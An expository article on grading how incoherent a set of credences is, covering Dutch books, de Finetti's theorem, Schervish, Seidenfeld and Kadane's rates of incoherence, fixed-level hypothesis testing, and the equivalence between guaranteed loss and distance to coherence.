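# How incoherent is an agent? Measuring incoherence in credences and the losses it permits

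## What makes credences incoherent, and why grade incoherence?

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a proposition. Credences are coherent when at least one probability function agrees with all of them, and incoherent otherwise. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it will stay dry has incoherent credences, since the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must sum to 1. The classic objection to incoherent credences, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, is that someone who bets according to them may accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible outcome.

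That objection only separates coherent credences from incoherent ones. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have since developed ways to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. Some measures are based on how much money the agent stands to lose, and others on the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models as well as to people.

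### Credences as betting prices

By convention, an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition A regards 0.6 as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. "Fair" means that the agent is willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. The amount the bet pays if A is true is its stake, and the price is proportional to the stake, so a bet on A with a stake of 10 costs 6. The agent sets only the prices, and an opponent, called the bettor, then chooses the propositions, the stakes, and who buys and who sells.

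A sign on the stake is enough to record the side. Let a positive stake mean that the agent buys the bet, and a negative stake that the agent sells it; a change of sign, as Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, explains, simply swaps the two roles. Now let a world be one logically possible assignment of true or false to all the propositions under discussion. Write cᵢ for the agent's credence in the i-th proposition, Sᵢ for the stake on it, and wᵢ for its truth value in world w (1 if true, 0 if false). The agent pays Sᵢcᵢ and collects Sᵢwᵢ. Over the whole set of bets, the agent's gain in world w is therefore

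S₁(w₁ − c₁) + S₂(w₂ − c₂) + … + Sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

A Dutch book is a finite set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, whose total net payoff to the agent is negative in every world. The guaranteed loss is the smallest amount the agent loses across all worlds.

The simplest case comes from *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002). An agent has credence 0.6 in A and credence 0.6 in not-A. A bettor sells the agent a one-unit bet on each for 0.6 apiece, so the agent pays 1.2 in all. Exactly one bet wins and pays 1, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not A is true. Schervish and colleagues show that the stakes can differ and the agent will still lose either way, as long as neither stake reaches 1.5 times the other. With a stake of 1 on A and 2 on not-A, the agent loses if A is true but gains 0.2 if A is false.

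By the agent's own credences, each bet has an expected gain of zero, and the sure loss appears only when the two are combined. Moving from two fair bets to a fair pair requires a further assumption, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the "Package Principle": an agent who ought to pay one price for a first bet and another for a second ought to pay the sum of those prices for both. Someone might reject this principle, because an agent who noticed that the two bets together guarantee a payment of 1 would hardly pay 1.2 for them, whatever the separate prices. But that agent would then have two prices for the same thing, and the Dutch book reveals this conflict.

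Incoherence is rarely so easy to see. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use forecasts of tomorrow's weather to distinguish two kinds of condition that coherent credences must meet. Some are equations, such as the requirement that the credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" add up to the credence in "rainy". Others are inequalities, such as the requirement that the credence in "warm" plus the credence in "rainy", minus the credence in "warm and rainy", not exceed 1. An agent might have credences of 0.8 in "warm", 0.7 in "rainy" and 0.3 in "warm and rainy". Each looks reasonable on its own, but together they give 1.2, which violates the inequality. The bettor sells the agent one-unit bets on "warm" and on "rainy" for a total of 1.5, and buys from the agent a one-unit bet on "warm and rainy" for 0.3. The agent therefore pays a net 1.2.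 If the day is warm, rainy or both, the agent gets back a net 1 and loses 0.2. If it is cold and dry, the agent gets back nothing and loses 1.2. The guaranteed loss is therefore 0.2.

### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved in 1931 that these examples are typical. For any finite list of propositions and any credences in them, either some probability function agrees with the credences or some choice of stakes makes a Dutch book against them, but not both. So credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

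The proof is geometrical, and the same picture recurs in nearly every measure of incoherence. Each proposition has an axis, so an assignment of credences is a point with one coordinate per proposition. Each world is also a point, with coordinate 1 for each proposition true there and 0 for each false one. A probability function spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight on the worlds where it is true. The coherent credences are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. They form the coherent set, a convex polytope (a flat-sided figure without dents or holes) whose corners are the worlds.

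For A and not-A, the space is a square. Only two of its corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are worlds, and the coherent set is the diagonal joining them. The credences (0.6, 0.6) lie just off this diagonal. For "rainy", "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy", the space is a cube. Three of its eight corners are worlds, and the coherent set is the triangle they form.

Suppose first that the agent's credences c lie outside the polytope, and let c* be the point of the polytope nearest to c. Take the coordinates of the arrow from c* to c as the stakes, so that S = c − c*. No world lies further in the arrow's direction than c*. If one did, a short step from c* towards it would stay inside the polytope and end closer to c, so c* would not be the nearest point. Moving from c to any world therefore means going back in the arrow's direction by at least the arrow's length. The agent's gain in that world is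 minus this backward distance times the arrow's length, so the agent loses in every world, as a Dutch book requires.

In the running example, the nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The arrow from the coherent point to the agent's credences is (0.1, 0.1), so the recipe gives a stake of 0.1 on A and 0.1 on not-A. This is the earlier book at a tenth of the size, and the agent loses 0.02 whether A is true or false.

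Suppose instead that c lies inside the polytope or on its surface. Then c is a weighted average of worlds. For any set of bets, the agent's gains in those worlds average to zero under the same weights, because the worlds average to c and their differences from c cancel. The gains therefore cannot all be negative, so the agent at least breaks even in some world.

Sources disagree about who deserves credit for this second half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats it as a separate "converse" theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. Mundici points to the pages of the 1931 paper on which de Finetti proved both directions, and concludes that there is no separate converse. The second half matters because without it, coherent credences might be just as open to exploitation as incoherent ones, and an agent would have no reason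 to think that becoming coherent helps.

It is harder to say what the theorem shows about rationality. An incoherent agent suffers the guaranteed loss only if the bets are placed, and it can decline to bet or may never meet a bettor clever enough to find the book. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also stressed that reversing every bet turns the sure loss into a sure gain. If the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 sells both bets, it takes in 1.2, pays out 1 and is 0.2 richer in every world. The threat of a sure loss is therefore a weak reason to be coherent. A better reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Ramsey and de Finetti, is that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency and the Dutch book is a symptom of it.

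Mundici supports this reading by showing that an agent with credence 1 in every proposition on a list is coherent exactly when the propositions can all be true together. Ordinary logical consistency is the special case of coherence in which the agent is certain of everything on the list. Such an agent pays the full stake for a bet on each proposition, and if the propositions cannot all be true, at least one bet must lose.

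### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

Suppose one agent's credences in A and not-A sum to 1.0001 and another's sum to 1.9. On a pair of one-dollar bets, one on A and one on not-A, the first agent loses a hundredth of a cent and the second loses ninety cents. De Finetti's criterion only separates coherent assignments from incoherent ones, so it classifies both agents as incoherent. Schervish and colleagues start from this limitation, arguing that it seems reasonable to expect some assignments to be more incoherent than others.

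The coarseness matters because no reasoner with limited time and memory can be fully coherent. Coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however complicated, and the work of checking a set of credences can grow very rapidly with the number of propositions. Incoherence may even be sensible. Suppose an agent sees a complicated formula that is a logical truth but has no idea whether it is one. A credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty without grounds, yet it lets the bettor buy a bet on the formula for 0.5 and collect 1 in every world.

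So everybody is in the second class, and the criterion therefore gives no guidance. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, compares the situation to a race that rewards runners only for crossing a finish line nobody can reach. Getting closer to the line earns nothing, so there is little point in running.

The epistemologists Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had turned this into an objection to probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. They argued that an appeal to ideally rational agents leaves probabilism either irrelevant to real people or implausible. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, concedes that coherence is not an absolute requirement but holds that it is an ideal, since an idealized agent who made no hidden logical errors in forming preferences would be coherent. An ideal can bear on what people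 should do even if no one attains it, provided that it makes sense to call some approximations better than others.

Zynda compares a reasoner to a machinist who has a specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, even with a skilled operator. But the specification still determines which of two finished parts is better, and it gives the workshop a reason to want a better lathe. The machinist is obliged only to bring the parts closer to the specification if the tools improve. Similarly, Zynda thinks that reasoners ought to come closer to coherence as their abilities allow, and that they have a reason to improve those abilities.

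The lathe analogy is convincing because the workshop has gauges and the part has a purpose. The gauges give "closer to a cylinder" a definite meaning, although an oval part and a tapered part miss in different ways, and someone must decide how to compare them. The purpose makes closeness matter, since a nearly round shaft turns in its bearing with less friction than a visibly bent one. Credences come with neither gauges nor a purpose of this kind, so Zynda's defence depends on a measure of incoherence and some reason to think that a lower reading on it is better for the agent.

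### The scaling problem

An agent's guaranteed loss depends on the bettor's stakes as well as the agent's credences, so the loss alone doesn't measure incoherence. If the bettor doubles both stakes against the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the guaranteed loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with stakes of 1,000 it is 200, though the credences are the same. As Schervish and colleagues observe, the size of the stake reflects how much the bettor wishes to bet far more than how incoherent the agent is. High enough stakes can even make a less incoherent agent lose more. An agent whose credences sum to 1.0001 loses ninety cents on a pair of $9,000 bets, the same amount that an agent whose credences sum to 1.9 loses on a pair of one-dollar bets. If the stakes against the first agent rise above $9,000 while the second agent's stay the same, the first agent loses more.

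The largest loss that a bettor can force is zero for every coherent agent and unlimited for every incoherent one, because a bettor who can guarantee a profit can multiply it by raising the stakes. The largest loss therefore separates coherent agents from incoherent ones but can't show which incoherent agents are worse. Capping the stakes would make it finite, but its value would then depend on the cap. Schervish and colleagues instead divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets, which they call a normalization, and define the rate of incoherence as the largest ratio that the bettor can force.

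## How can a guaranteed loss be turned into a measure?

Dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets requires two choices, which Schervish and colleagues treat separately. The first is how to measure the size of a single bet, since there is more than one natural way. The second is how to combine the sizes of different bets, since a Dutch book usually contains several.

### The size of a single bet

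Suppose an agent buys a one-dollar bet on A from a bettor for 60 cents. The agent can lose at most 60 cents. The bettor can lose at most 40 cents, because it keeps the 60 cents even if it has to pay out a dollar. If the two didn't trust each other, a third party could ask each to deposit its largest possible loss in advance. Schervish and colleagues call these deposits escrows and use both as measures of the bet's size, so the agent's escrow is 0.6 and the bettor's escrow is 0.4. They also use the absolute stake, which is 1 here, and call it neutral because it is the same for both sides.

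If the agent has credence c and buys a bet with stake S, the agent's escrow is Sc and the bettor's escrow is S(1 − c). If the agent sells the bet, the two amounts swap. Either way, they add up to the absolute value of the stake, as long as c lies between 0 and 1.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, began with only the two escrows and treated each bet as an investment by both parties. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the agent's escrow gives the share of its deposit that the agent is certain to lose. Robert Nau's more flexible framework, proposed in 1989, includes this rate as a special case. Dividing the loss by the bettor's escrow gives the bettor's certain return on the deposit, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, call the rate of profit. A trader looking for arbitrage (a riskless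 profit from inconsistent prices) would want to know this rate, and the 1998 paper lists financial markets among the possible applications. The neutral measure's inventors found no such practical meaning for it, though for a true-or-false proposition it is the total that the two parties deposit.

### Combining the sizes of several bets

Schervish and colleagues require the size of a Dutch book to depend only on the sizes of the individual bets in it, because offsetting the gains on one bet against the losses on another is, they point out, already part of measuring incoherence. Suppose size were instead the most the agent could lose on the whole book. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A loses exactly 0.2 in every world on a pair of one-unit bets, so 0.2 is also the most it can lose on the pair, and the ratio of loss to size is 1. The ratio would still be 1 if both credences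 were 0.51 or both were 0.9.

They then impose seven conditions on the function that combines the individual sizes into a total:

- Multiplying every size by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number.
- The order of the bets makes no difference.
- The total never falls when one of the sizes rises.
- A bet of size zero adds nothing.
- The total never exceeds the sum of the sizes.
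- Small changes in the sizes make only small changes in the total.
- The total for a single bet is the size of that bet.

The condition about multiplication removes the scaling problem, because doubling all the stakes now doubles the total size as well as the guaranteed loss.

Many functions meet all seven conditions, and they all lie between the maximum, which is the size of the largest bet alone, and the sum of the sizes. The conditions rule out anything above the sum. Nothing can fall below the maximum, because shrinking every bet except the largest to zero cannot raise the combined size, and it leaves the combined size equal to that of the largest bet. The square root of the sum of the squared sizes is one of the functions in between. Three ways to size a single bet and two extreme ways to combine the sizes give six rates, which Schervish and colleagues call by names such as neutral/sum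 and neutral/max. The two neutral rates are also distances to coherence.

### Computing the rate

With a normalization chosen, the formula for the rate of incoherence is:

rate = maximum over all stakes of (guaranteed loss ÷ total size of the bets).

Suppose again that an agent has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and that the stakes of the two bets are 1 and r, with r ≤ 1. The agent pays 0.6(1 + r) and gets back at most 1, so the guaranteed loss is 0.6r − 0.4 when this is positive. Under neutral/sum, the bettor divides the loss by 1 + r. The ratio rises with r and reaches its maximum of 0.1 when the stakes are equal. Under neutral/max, the bettor divides the loss by the larger stake, 1, and the maximum is 0.2, also at equal stakes.

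The method also covers agents who quote separate prices for buying and selling, as currency dealers do. The lower price is the most the agent will pay for a bet, and the upper price is the least it will accept to sell one. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and the agent offers to sell, for 0.3 each, three bets that pay 1 if their respective candidates win. The bettor buys all three for 0.9 and is sure to collect 1, so the agent is sure to lose 0.1.

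The three candidates form a partition, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true, and Schervish and colleagues have simple formulas for partitions. Let there be n propositions, or cells, and let the agent's upper prices for them add up to q, which is less than 1. The bettor buys a one-unit bet on every cell, and the agent loses 1 − q. The agent's escrows add up to n − q, the bettor's to q, and the absolute stakes to n. The rates are therefore

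- (1 − q)/(n − q) for agent's escrow/sum,
- (1 − q)/q for bettor's escrow/sum, and
- (1 − q)/n for neutral/sum.

Unequal stakes would not help the bettor. Only one bet pays, and in the worst case it is the one with the smallest stake. Raising any other stake above the smallest therefore adds to the cost without adding to the guaranteed return.

| Size of a single bet | 0.6 on each of A and not-A: sum | 0.6 on each of A and not-A: max | Three cells sold at 0.3: sum | Three cells sold at 0.3: max |
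|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's escrow | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| Bettor's escrow | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Absolute stake (neutral) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

A rate means little unless one knows its normalization, since 0.1 and 0.5 in the table describe the same agent. All six rates rank the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 as more incoherent than the one selling three cells at 0.3, but the rates don't always give the same ranking. For an agent who sells bets on ten cells at 0.08 each, for a total of 0.8, bettor's escrow/sum is 0.25, compared with 0.111 for the three-cell agent. Agent's escrow/sum falls from 0.048 to 0.022, and neutral/sum from 0.033 to 0.02.

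The agent's escrow does worse here because it includes a deposit of 0.92 for each of the ten bets, or 9.2 in all, though the agent could never owe more than 1 in total. A real third party would notice this and ask for less, but that would require netting the bets against each other, which Schervish and colleagues ruled out.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask whether rounding a probability distribution to two decimal places is as bad as rounding it to ten. For three equally likely cells, rounding to two places is much worse by the neutral/sum rate. Each cell is priced at 0.33, so the prices add up to 0.99 and the rate is about 0.003. With ten decimal places, the rate is about 0.00000000003.

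### Why the best Dutch book may leave out a bet

When the agent pays too much for bets instead of charging too little, the bettor sells bets to the agent. Suppose the agent's lower prices on a partition add up to p > 1. The bettor sells the agent a one-unit bet on every cell, so the agent pays p and gets back 1. This set of bets is the bettor's best book under agent's escrow/sum, and the rate is (p − 1)/p.

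Under the other two sum normalizations, the bettor can sometimes get a higher rate with fewer bets. Schervish and colleagues give the example of lower prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 on three cells. If the bettor sells all three bets, the agent loses 0.6 on stakes totalling 3, which is a neutral/sum rate of 0.2. If the bettor sells only the bets priced at 0.8 and 0.7, the agent pays 1.5 and gets back at most 1, losing at least 0.5 on stakes totalling 2, which is a rate of 0.25. Including the bet priced at 0.1 lowers the rate because it adds only 0.1 to the loss but 1 to the total stakes.

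The best book can also change with the normalization. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider lower prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the loss is measured against the bettor's escrow, selling the agent all three bets yields 0.5 on deposits of 1.5, or one third. Leaving out the bet priced at 0.2 yields 0.3 on deposits of 0.7, a better rate of three sevenths. The bettor should include that bet only if its price exceeds 0.3, since a bet at 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss and 0.7 to the deposits, which leaves the rate unchanged. But under neutral/sum the bettor should sell all three bets, because the rate is 0.167 with the third bet and 0.15 without it.

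Changing some of the agent's prices can therefore leave the rate unchanged. In the example with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, the agent could change its lower price of 0.1 to anything from 0 to 0.25 and the neutral/sum rate would stay the same.

### Choosing between the normalizations

A good measure should change only slightly when the credences change slightly. Rates based on the escrows can fail this test. An agent who will pay $1.01 for a contract that pays exactly $1 in every world loses a cent for certain. A cent is also the most the agent can lose, so the rate based on the agent's escrow is 1. An agent who will pay $1.90 loses 90 cents out of a possible 90, so the rate is again 1, but it is 0 at a price of exactly $1. The bettor cannot lose by selling the contract at either of the higher prices, so the bettor's escrow is zero and the rate based on it jumps from 0 at $1 to infinity. The neutral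 rate is the overpayment, which is 0.01 at $1.01 and 0.90 at $1.90.

Schervish and colleagues report that neutral/sum always gives a continuous rate, and that every neutral normalization does so if the bettor has only finitely many bets to choose from. The escrows give continuous rates only if each price is coherent on its own and not at the limit of coherence.

This matters most for mistakes about logic and mathematics, where a single credence can be incoherent on its own. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every world, so an agent with any credence below 1 in that proposition is incoherent. When the loss is divided by the agent's escrow, a credence of 0.99 is as bad as a credence of 0.1, because in both cases the agent loses everything it could lose. The neutral normalization, which Seidenfeld and colleagues use for such cases, gives rates of 0.01 and 0.9.

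Schervish and colleagues also test the normalizations for dominance. If the same stakes make a Dutch book against two agents and one of them always loses more, that agent should not be rated less incoherent on those bets. The neutral normalization always satisfies this requirement because it doesn't depend on the agents' prices. The escrows satisfy it only if the book contains no bet that the party whose escrow is used is sure to win. Such a bet needs no deposit, so changing its price may change the loss without changing the escrow.

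When bets concern quantities instead of true-or-false propositions, both escrow rates have the advantage of staying the same under a change of units. The neutral rate does not. If an agent will pay $1.01 for a contract worth $1, its neutral rate is 0.01 in dollars but 1 in cents. Schervish and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because an agent who sets a price for one contract is free to set an unrelated price for a contract that pays a hundred times as much. The difficulty doesn't arise for credences, since every bet pays either nothing or its stake. That makes the neutral rate the better choice for grading credences, though the escrow rates remain useful to someone who wants to know what share of a deposit is at risk.

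### Testing every hypothesis at the 5 per cent level

The three statisticians wanted their rates partly to judge statistical methods. Their 2002 paper *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* starts from the old criticism that testing every hypothesis at the same level, such as 0.05, is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. A rate of incoherence can help to show how large the inconsistency is.

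In the simplest case, a statistician must decide whether an unknown mean is 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1 (the alternative). The evidence is a measurement that varies around the true mean with a known standard deviation. The statistician rejects the null hypothesis if the measurement is above some cut-off. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, and retaining a false one is a miss. A higher cut-off makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. By convention, the statistician sets the cut-off so that the probability of a false alarm is 0.05, whatever the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 1.645 and the probability of a miss is 0.74. With a standard deviation of 2, the cut-off is 3.29 and the probability of a miss is 0.87.

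Such a statistician states no credences and offers no bets, so Schervish and colleagues build a Dutch book from his or her choices between tests. A test's risk function gives its expected loss under each hypothesis. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the risk is the probability of a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true and the probability of a miss when it is false. A statistician who prefers one test to another would rather bear the preferred test's risk. From this they infer that the statistician should accept a trade that involves paying out the preferred test's risk and receiving the other's.

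Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the statistician prefers the 0.05 test to the 0.10 test. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistician receives 0.10, pays 0.05 and gains 0.05. If it is false, the statistician receives 0.61, pays 0.74 and loses 0.13. These are the payoffs from buying a bet on the null hypothesis at a price of 0.7217 per unit, with a stake of about 0.18. Now suppose the standard deviation is 2 and the statistician prefers the 0.05 test to the 0.01 test. This trade loses 0.04 if the null hypothesis is true and gains 0.092 if it is false, which amounts to selling a bet on the null hypothesis at 0.6975 per unit. The bettor scales both trades to a stake of 1. The statistician then buys the bet at 0.7217, sells it at 0.6975, and loses 0.0242 whichever hypothesis is true. The statistician's escrows are 0.7217 and 0.3025, so the rate is 0.024.

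The bettor can do better by offering tests whose levels are closer to 0.05. With levels of 0.06 and 0.04, the statistician buys at about 0.75 and sells at about 0.67. As the levels approach 0.05, the prices approach 0.7586 and 0.6676. These limits are the statistician's implied priors, the credences in the null hypothesis that would make the 0.05 test the best choice. When the standard deviation is 1, a measurement at the cut-off is 3.14 times as likely under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. A statistician who is indifferent between rejecting and retaining the null hypothesis at that point must have started out considering it 3.14 times as probable as the alternative, a credence of 0.7586. When the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 2.01 and the credence is 0.6676.

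The rate is highest when the statistician buys at the higher implied prior, p₀, and sells at the lower one, p₁. The statistician then loses p₀ − p₁, and the statistician's escrows add up to 1 + p₀ − p₁. For this pair of tests, the rate is 0.091/1.091, or 0.083.

The incoherence can be larger with other standard deviations. If they are 1 and 0.25, the implied priors are 0.759 and 0.195, and the same formula gives 0.36. The standard deviation of an average falls from 1 to 0.25 when a study collects sixteen times as many observations, so a researcher who uses the 0.05 level for both a small study and a much larger one can be quite badly incoherent.

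Schervish and colleagues find much lower rates for another classical method, minimax estimation, which chooses the estimate whose worst-case risk is lowest. When the method estimates the probability of success from n trials, its answer is the proportion of successes after adding √n imaginary trials, half of them successes, to the data. These imaginary trials act as a prior, so the implied prior changes with the size of the study, which is no evidence about the probability of success. Schervish and colleagues reach a rate of 0.0011 by trading risk functions for studies with one trial and four trials. This is a neutral/sum rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.083 for testing. It is also the best rate within only one family of trades, and they leave the true maximum as an open problem.

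### Does the result matter to scientists who don't bet?

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that the Dutch book gives a scientist any reason to change methods. The Dutch book depends on multiplying each trade by a number the bettor chooses, and Malinsky finds nothing in laboratory practice that corresponds to this number. It can't be the number of times the scientist runs the test, because repeating a test on the same data gains nothing, and no one can run a test 5.6 times. It might be the probability that a coin toss selects one test over another, but statisticians disagree about whether a test that the coin could have selected, but didn't, bears on the evidence. Malinsky adds that Schervish and colleagues were trying to measure incoherence and never claimed that their result should make scientists change their methods.

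Malinsky then gives the same mathematical argument without the bets. Someone who will run several tests can add up their risks, and the fixed-level convention gives a worse total than necessary. In a table of error rates from the 2019 presentation by Seidenfeld and colleagues, one study has a standard deviation of 1.33 and another has 0.33. Testing both at 0.05 gives miss probabilities of 0.814 and 0.088, which add up to 0.902. Testing the less precise study at 0.07 and the more precise one at 0.03 gives 0.766 and 0.131, or 0.897 in total. The false-alarm probabilities add up to 0.10 either way, so the scientist can expect fewer misses without expecting more false alarms.

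The improvement is possible because false alarms and misses trade off at different rates in the two studies. If the scientist allows slightly more false alarms in the less precise study and reduces them by the same amount in the more precise one, the first change prevents more misses than the second adds. Someone who tests at a fixed level ignores this difference.

This argument is harder to dismiss than the Dutch book because it needs no bettor, priors or coin. It only applies the classical statistician's own rule of preferring lower risk to a series of tests. A scientist could still reply that each study should be judged separately, but this is hard to maintain in a long research programme. Malinsky's example is particle physics, where journals generally accept a claim to have found a new particle only if the false-alarm probability is at most about 3 in 10 million, however much data the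 experiment has collected.

### Why tests of a sharp null hypothesis escape

Researchers often want to know whether a mean is exactly 0, without naming a particular alternative. Statisticians call the hypothesis that it is exactly 0 a sharp null hypothesis. Schervish and colleagues show that trades of risk functions cannot make a Dutch book against someone who tests such a hypothesis at a fixed level.

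A Dutch book has to cause a loss in every world, and here each possible value of the mean is a separate world. If the mean is very large, the fixed-level test almost never misses, so its risk is close to zero and the statistician can lose almost nothing in any trade.

Putting a limit on the mean doesn't help the bettor. A mean of 0.0001 produces almost the same data as a mean of 0, so any test rejects the null hypothesis almost equally often at both means. But rejection is an error if the mean is 0 and correct if it is 0.0001. When both errors cost the same, a trade that gains the statistician 0.01 at a mean of 0 therefore loses them about 0.01 at a mean very close to 0, and vice versa. The same holds for any finite combination of trades, so none can make the statistician lose money at both means.

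If there is no Dutch book, some coherent credences should fit the statistician's preferences. Schervish and colleagues identify them, and they are strange. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the statistician must give the same credence to the mean being exactly 0 as to it being nonzero but closer to 0 than any positive number one could name. All the remaining credence must go to means larger in size than any number one could name, so a mean between 0.1 and 100 gets none. These credences also make every level as good as every other, so they give no reason to prefer 0.05. A rate of zero is therefore a poor defence of the practice, since hardly anyone would hold the credences that make it coherent.

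The escape also fails if the statistician follows the common advice to choose the level according to how costly the errors are. Suppose a statistician tests at 0.10 when both errors cost the same and at 0.05 when a false alarm costs twice as much as a miss. If everyone knows that the mean lies within 4 of zero, Schervish and colleagues can make a Dutch book from two trades, with a guaranteed loss of about 0.00016. The test at equal costs requires as much credence right beside zero as at zero, and the test at the doubled cost requires twice as much beside zero as at zero. Both requirements can hold only if both credences are zero. All the credence must then go to means beyond every bound, which is impossible when the mean lies within 4 of zero.

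## Is guaranteed loss the same as distance from coherence?

The rates of incoherence defined so far depend on what a bettor can win. Another approach is to measure, without a bettor, the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly worked with bets, while computer scientists, who wanted to repair databases of conflicting probabilities, have mostly worked with distances. The two approaches give the same numbers if the limit on the bettor's stakes matches the distance measure.

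### Measuring the distance

Let c be the agent's list of credences and p a point of the coherent set. The errors are the differences cᵢ − pᵢ, one for each proposition. A norm combines them into a single length, and the distance to coherence is the smallest length that any coherent p gives. The usual norms are

- L1, the sum of the absolute errors,
- L2, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and
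- L∞ (L-infinity), the largest absolute error.

The L1, L2 and L∞ distances differ in how they weigh one large error against many small ones. Suppose one agent has a single credence that is off by 0.3, and another has ten credences that are each off by 0.05. Under L1 the ten small errors are worse, at 0.5 against 0.3. Under L2 the single error is worse, at 0.3 against 0.16, because squaring shrinks small errors more than large ones. Under L∞ only the largest error counts, so the gap is wider, at 0.3 against 0.05.

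The smallest repair can also differ between norms. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, give the example of an agent with credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B, 0.3 in "A and B", and 0.2 in "exactly one of A and B". Adding the probabilities of A and B counts the worlds where both are true twice, so the sum must equal twice the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "exactly one". Here the sum is 0.6, but the other side is 0.8. The smallest repair under L1 changes only one credence, lowering "A and B" by 0.1, because that credence counts double. The smallest repair under L∞ moves all four credences by 0.04. The smallest under L2 also moves all four, but it moves "A and B" by 0.057 and the others by 0.029 each, for a length of 0.076.

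Some measures of dissimilarity are not norms at all. Hess and Levine discuss the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single proposition is

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)).

This is the average extra surprise, on a logarithmic scale, of someone who holds credence c when the true probability is p. Adding it up over the propositions and minimizing over the coherent set gives a measure of incoherence that penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For example, one agent might have credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and another 0.95 and 0.25. Both pairs add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so all three norms put the agents equally far from coherence, but the KL divergence is 0.041 for the first agent and 0.090 for the second. An agent who is certain of both A and not-A is infinitely far from coherence by this measure.

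A divergence need not be symmetric, and swapping p and c in the KL formula changes the nearest coherent point. Suppose an agent gives credences of 0.9 and 0.5 to two wordings of the same proposition. Under the formula above, the nearest coherent credence has odds equal to the geometric mean of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. With p and c swapped, it is the plain average, 0.7. Hess and Levine give a reason to prefer the swapped version when each credence is a frequency observed in the same number of independent trials. In that case, it picks the coherent probabilities that make those observations most likely.

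### The equality and its proof

Connecting distances with bets requires the dual norm. Suppose the stakes S must have length at most 1 under some norm. The dual norm of a list of errors e is then the largest possible value of S₁e₁ + … + Sₙeₙ.

If the absolute stakes sum to at most 1, the best choice is to put the whole stake on the largest error, so the dual norm is L∞. If each absolute stake is at most 1, the best choice is to stake the full 1 on every proposition, with the sign that makes its term positive. This gives the sum of the absolute errors, which is L1. If the Euclidean length of the stakes is at most 1, the best choice is to make them proportional to the errors, which gives L2 again.

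The largest guaranteed loss, with stakes of length at most 1 under one norm, equals the distance to coherence under the dual norm. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) proves this for L∞, and the same steps work for any norm.

Begin with the agent's loss. In world w it is S₁(c₁ − w₁) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − wₙ), or S·(c − w) for short, and the guaranteed loss is the smallest of these amounts. Replacing the worlds by all the coherent points doesn't change the minimum. A coherent point p is a weighted average of worlds, so S·(c − p) is the same weighted average of the losses in those worlds, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. The bettor's problem is therefore to find

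max over S of (min over p of S·(c − p)).

Now treat this as a game. The bettor chooses S and wants the amount S·(c − p) to be large, while an opponent chooses a coherent p and wants it to be small. In the expression above, the bettor moves first and the opponent responds. The bettor would do at least as well by moving second. But von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order makes no difference here. It requires that the amount be linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed, apart from a constant, and that each player choose from a convex set that is closed and bounded. The permitted stakes and the coherent set both qualify. So the largest guaranteed loss also equals

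min over p of (max over S of S·(c − p)).

For any fixed p, the inner maximum is by definition the dual norm of c − p. Minimizing this norm over the coherent points p gives the distance from c to coherence, which completes the proof.

The swap has a geometrical explanation. If the distance to coherence is d, the points less than d away from c form a convex region that doesn't overlap the coherent set, so a plane separates the two. The bettor chooses stakes S perpendicular to this plane, pointing from the coherent set towards c, and scales them to length 1. Then S·(c − p) is at least d for every coherent point p, so the bettor can commit to these stakes in advance and still be sure of winning d. For L2, this is the argument from de Finetti's theorem, in which the stakes point from the nearest coherent point towards c.

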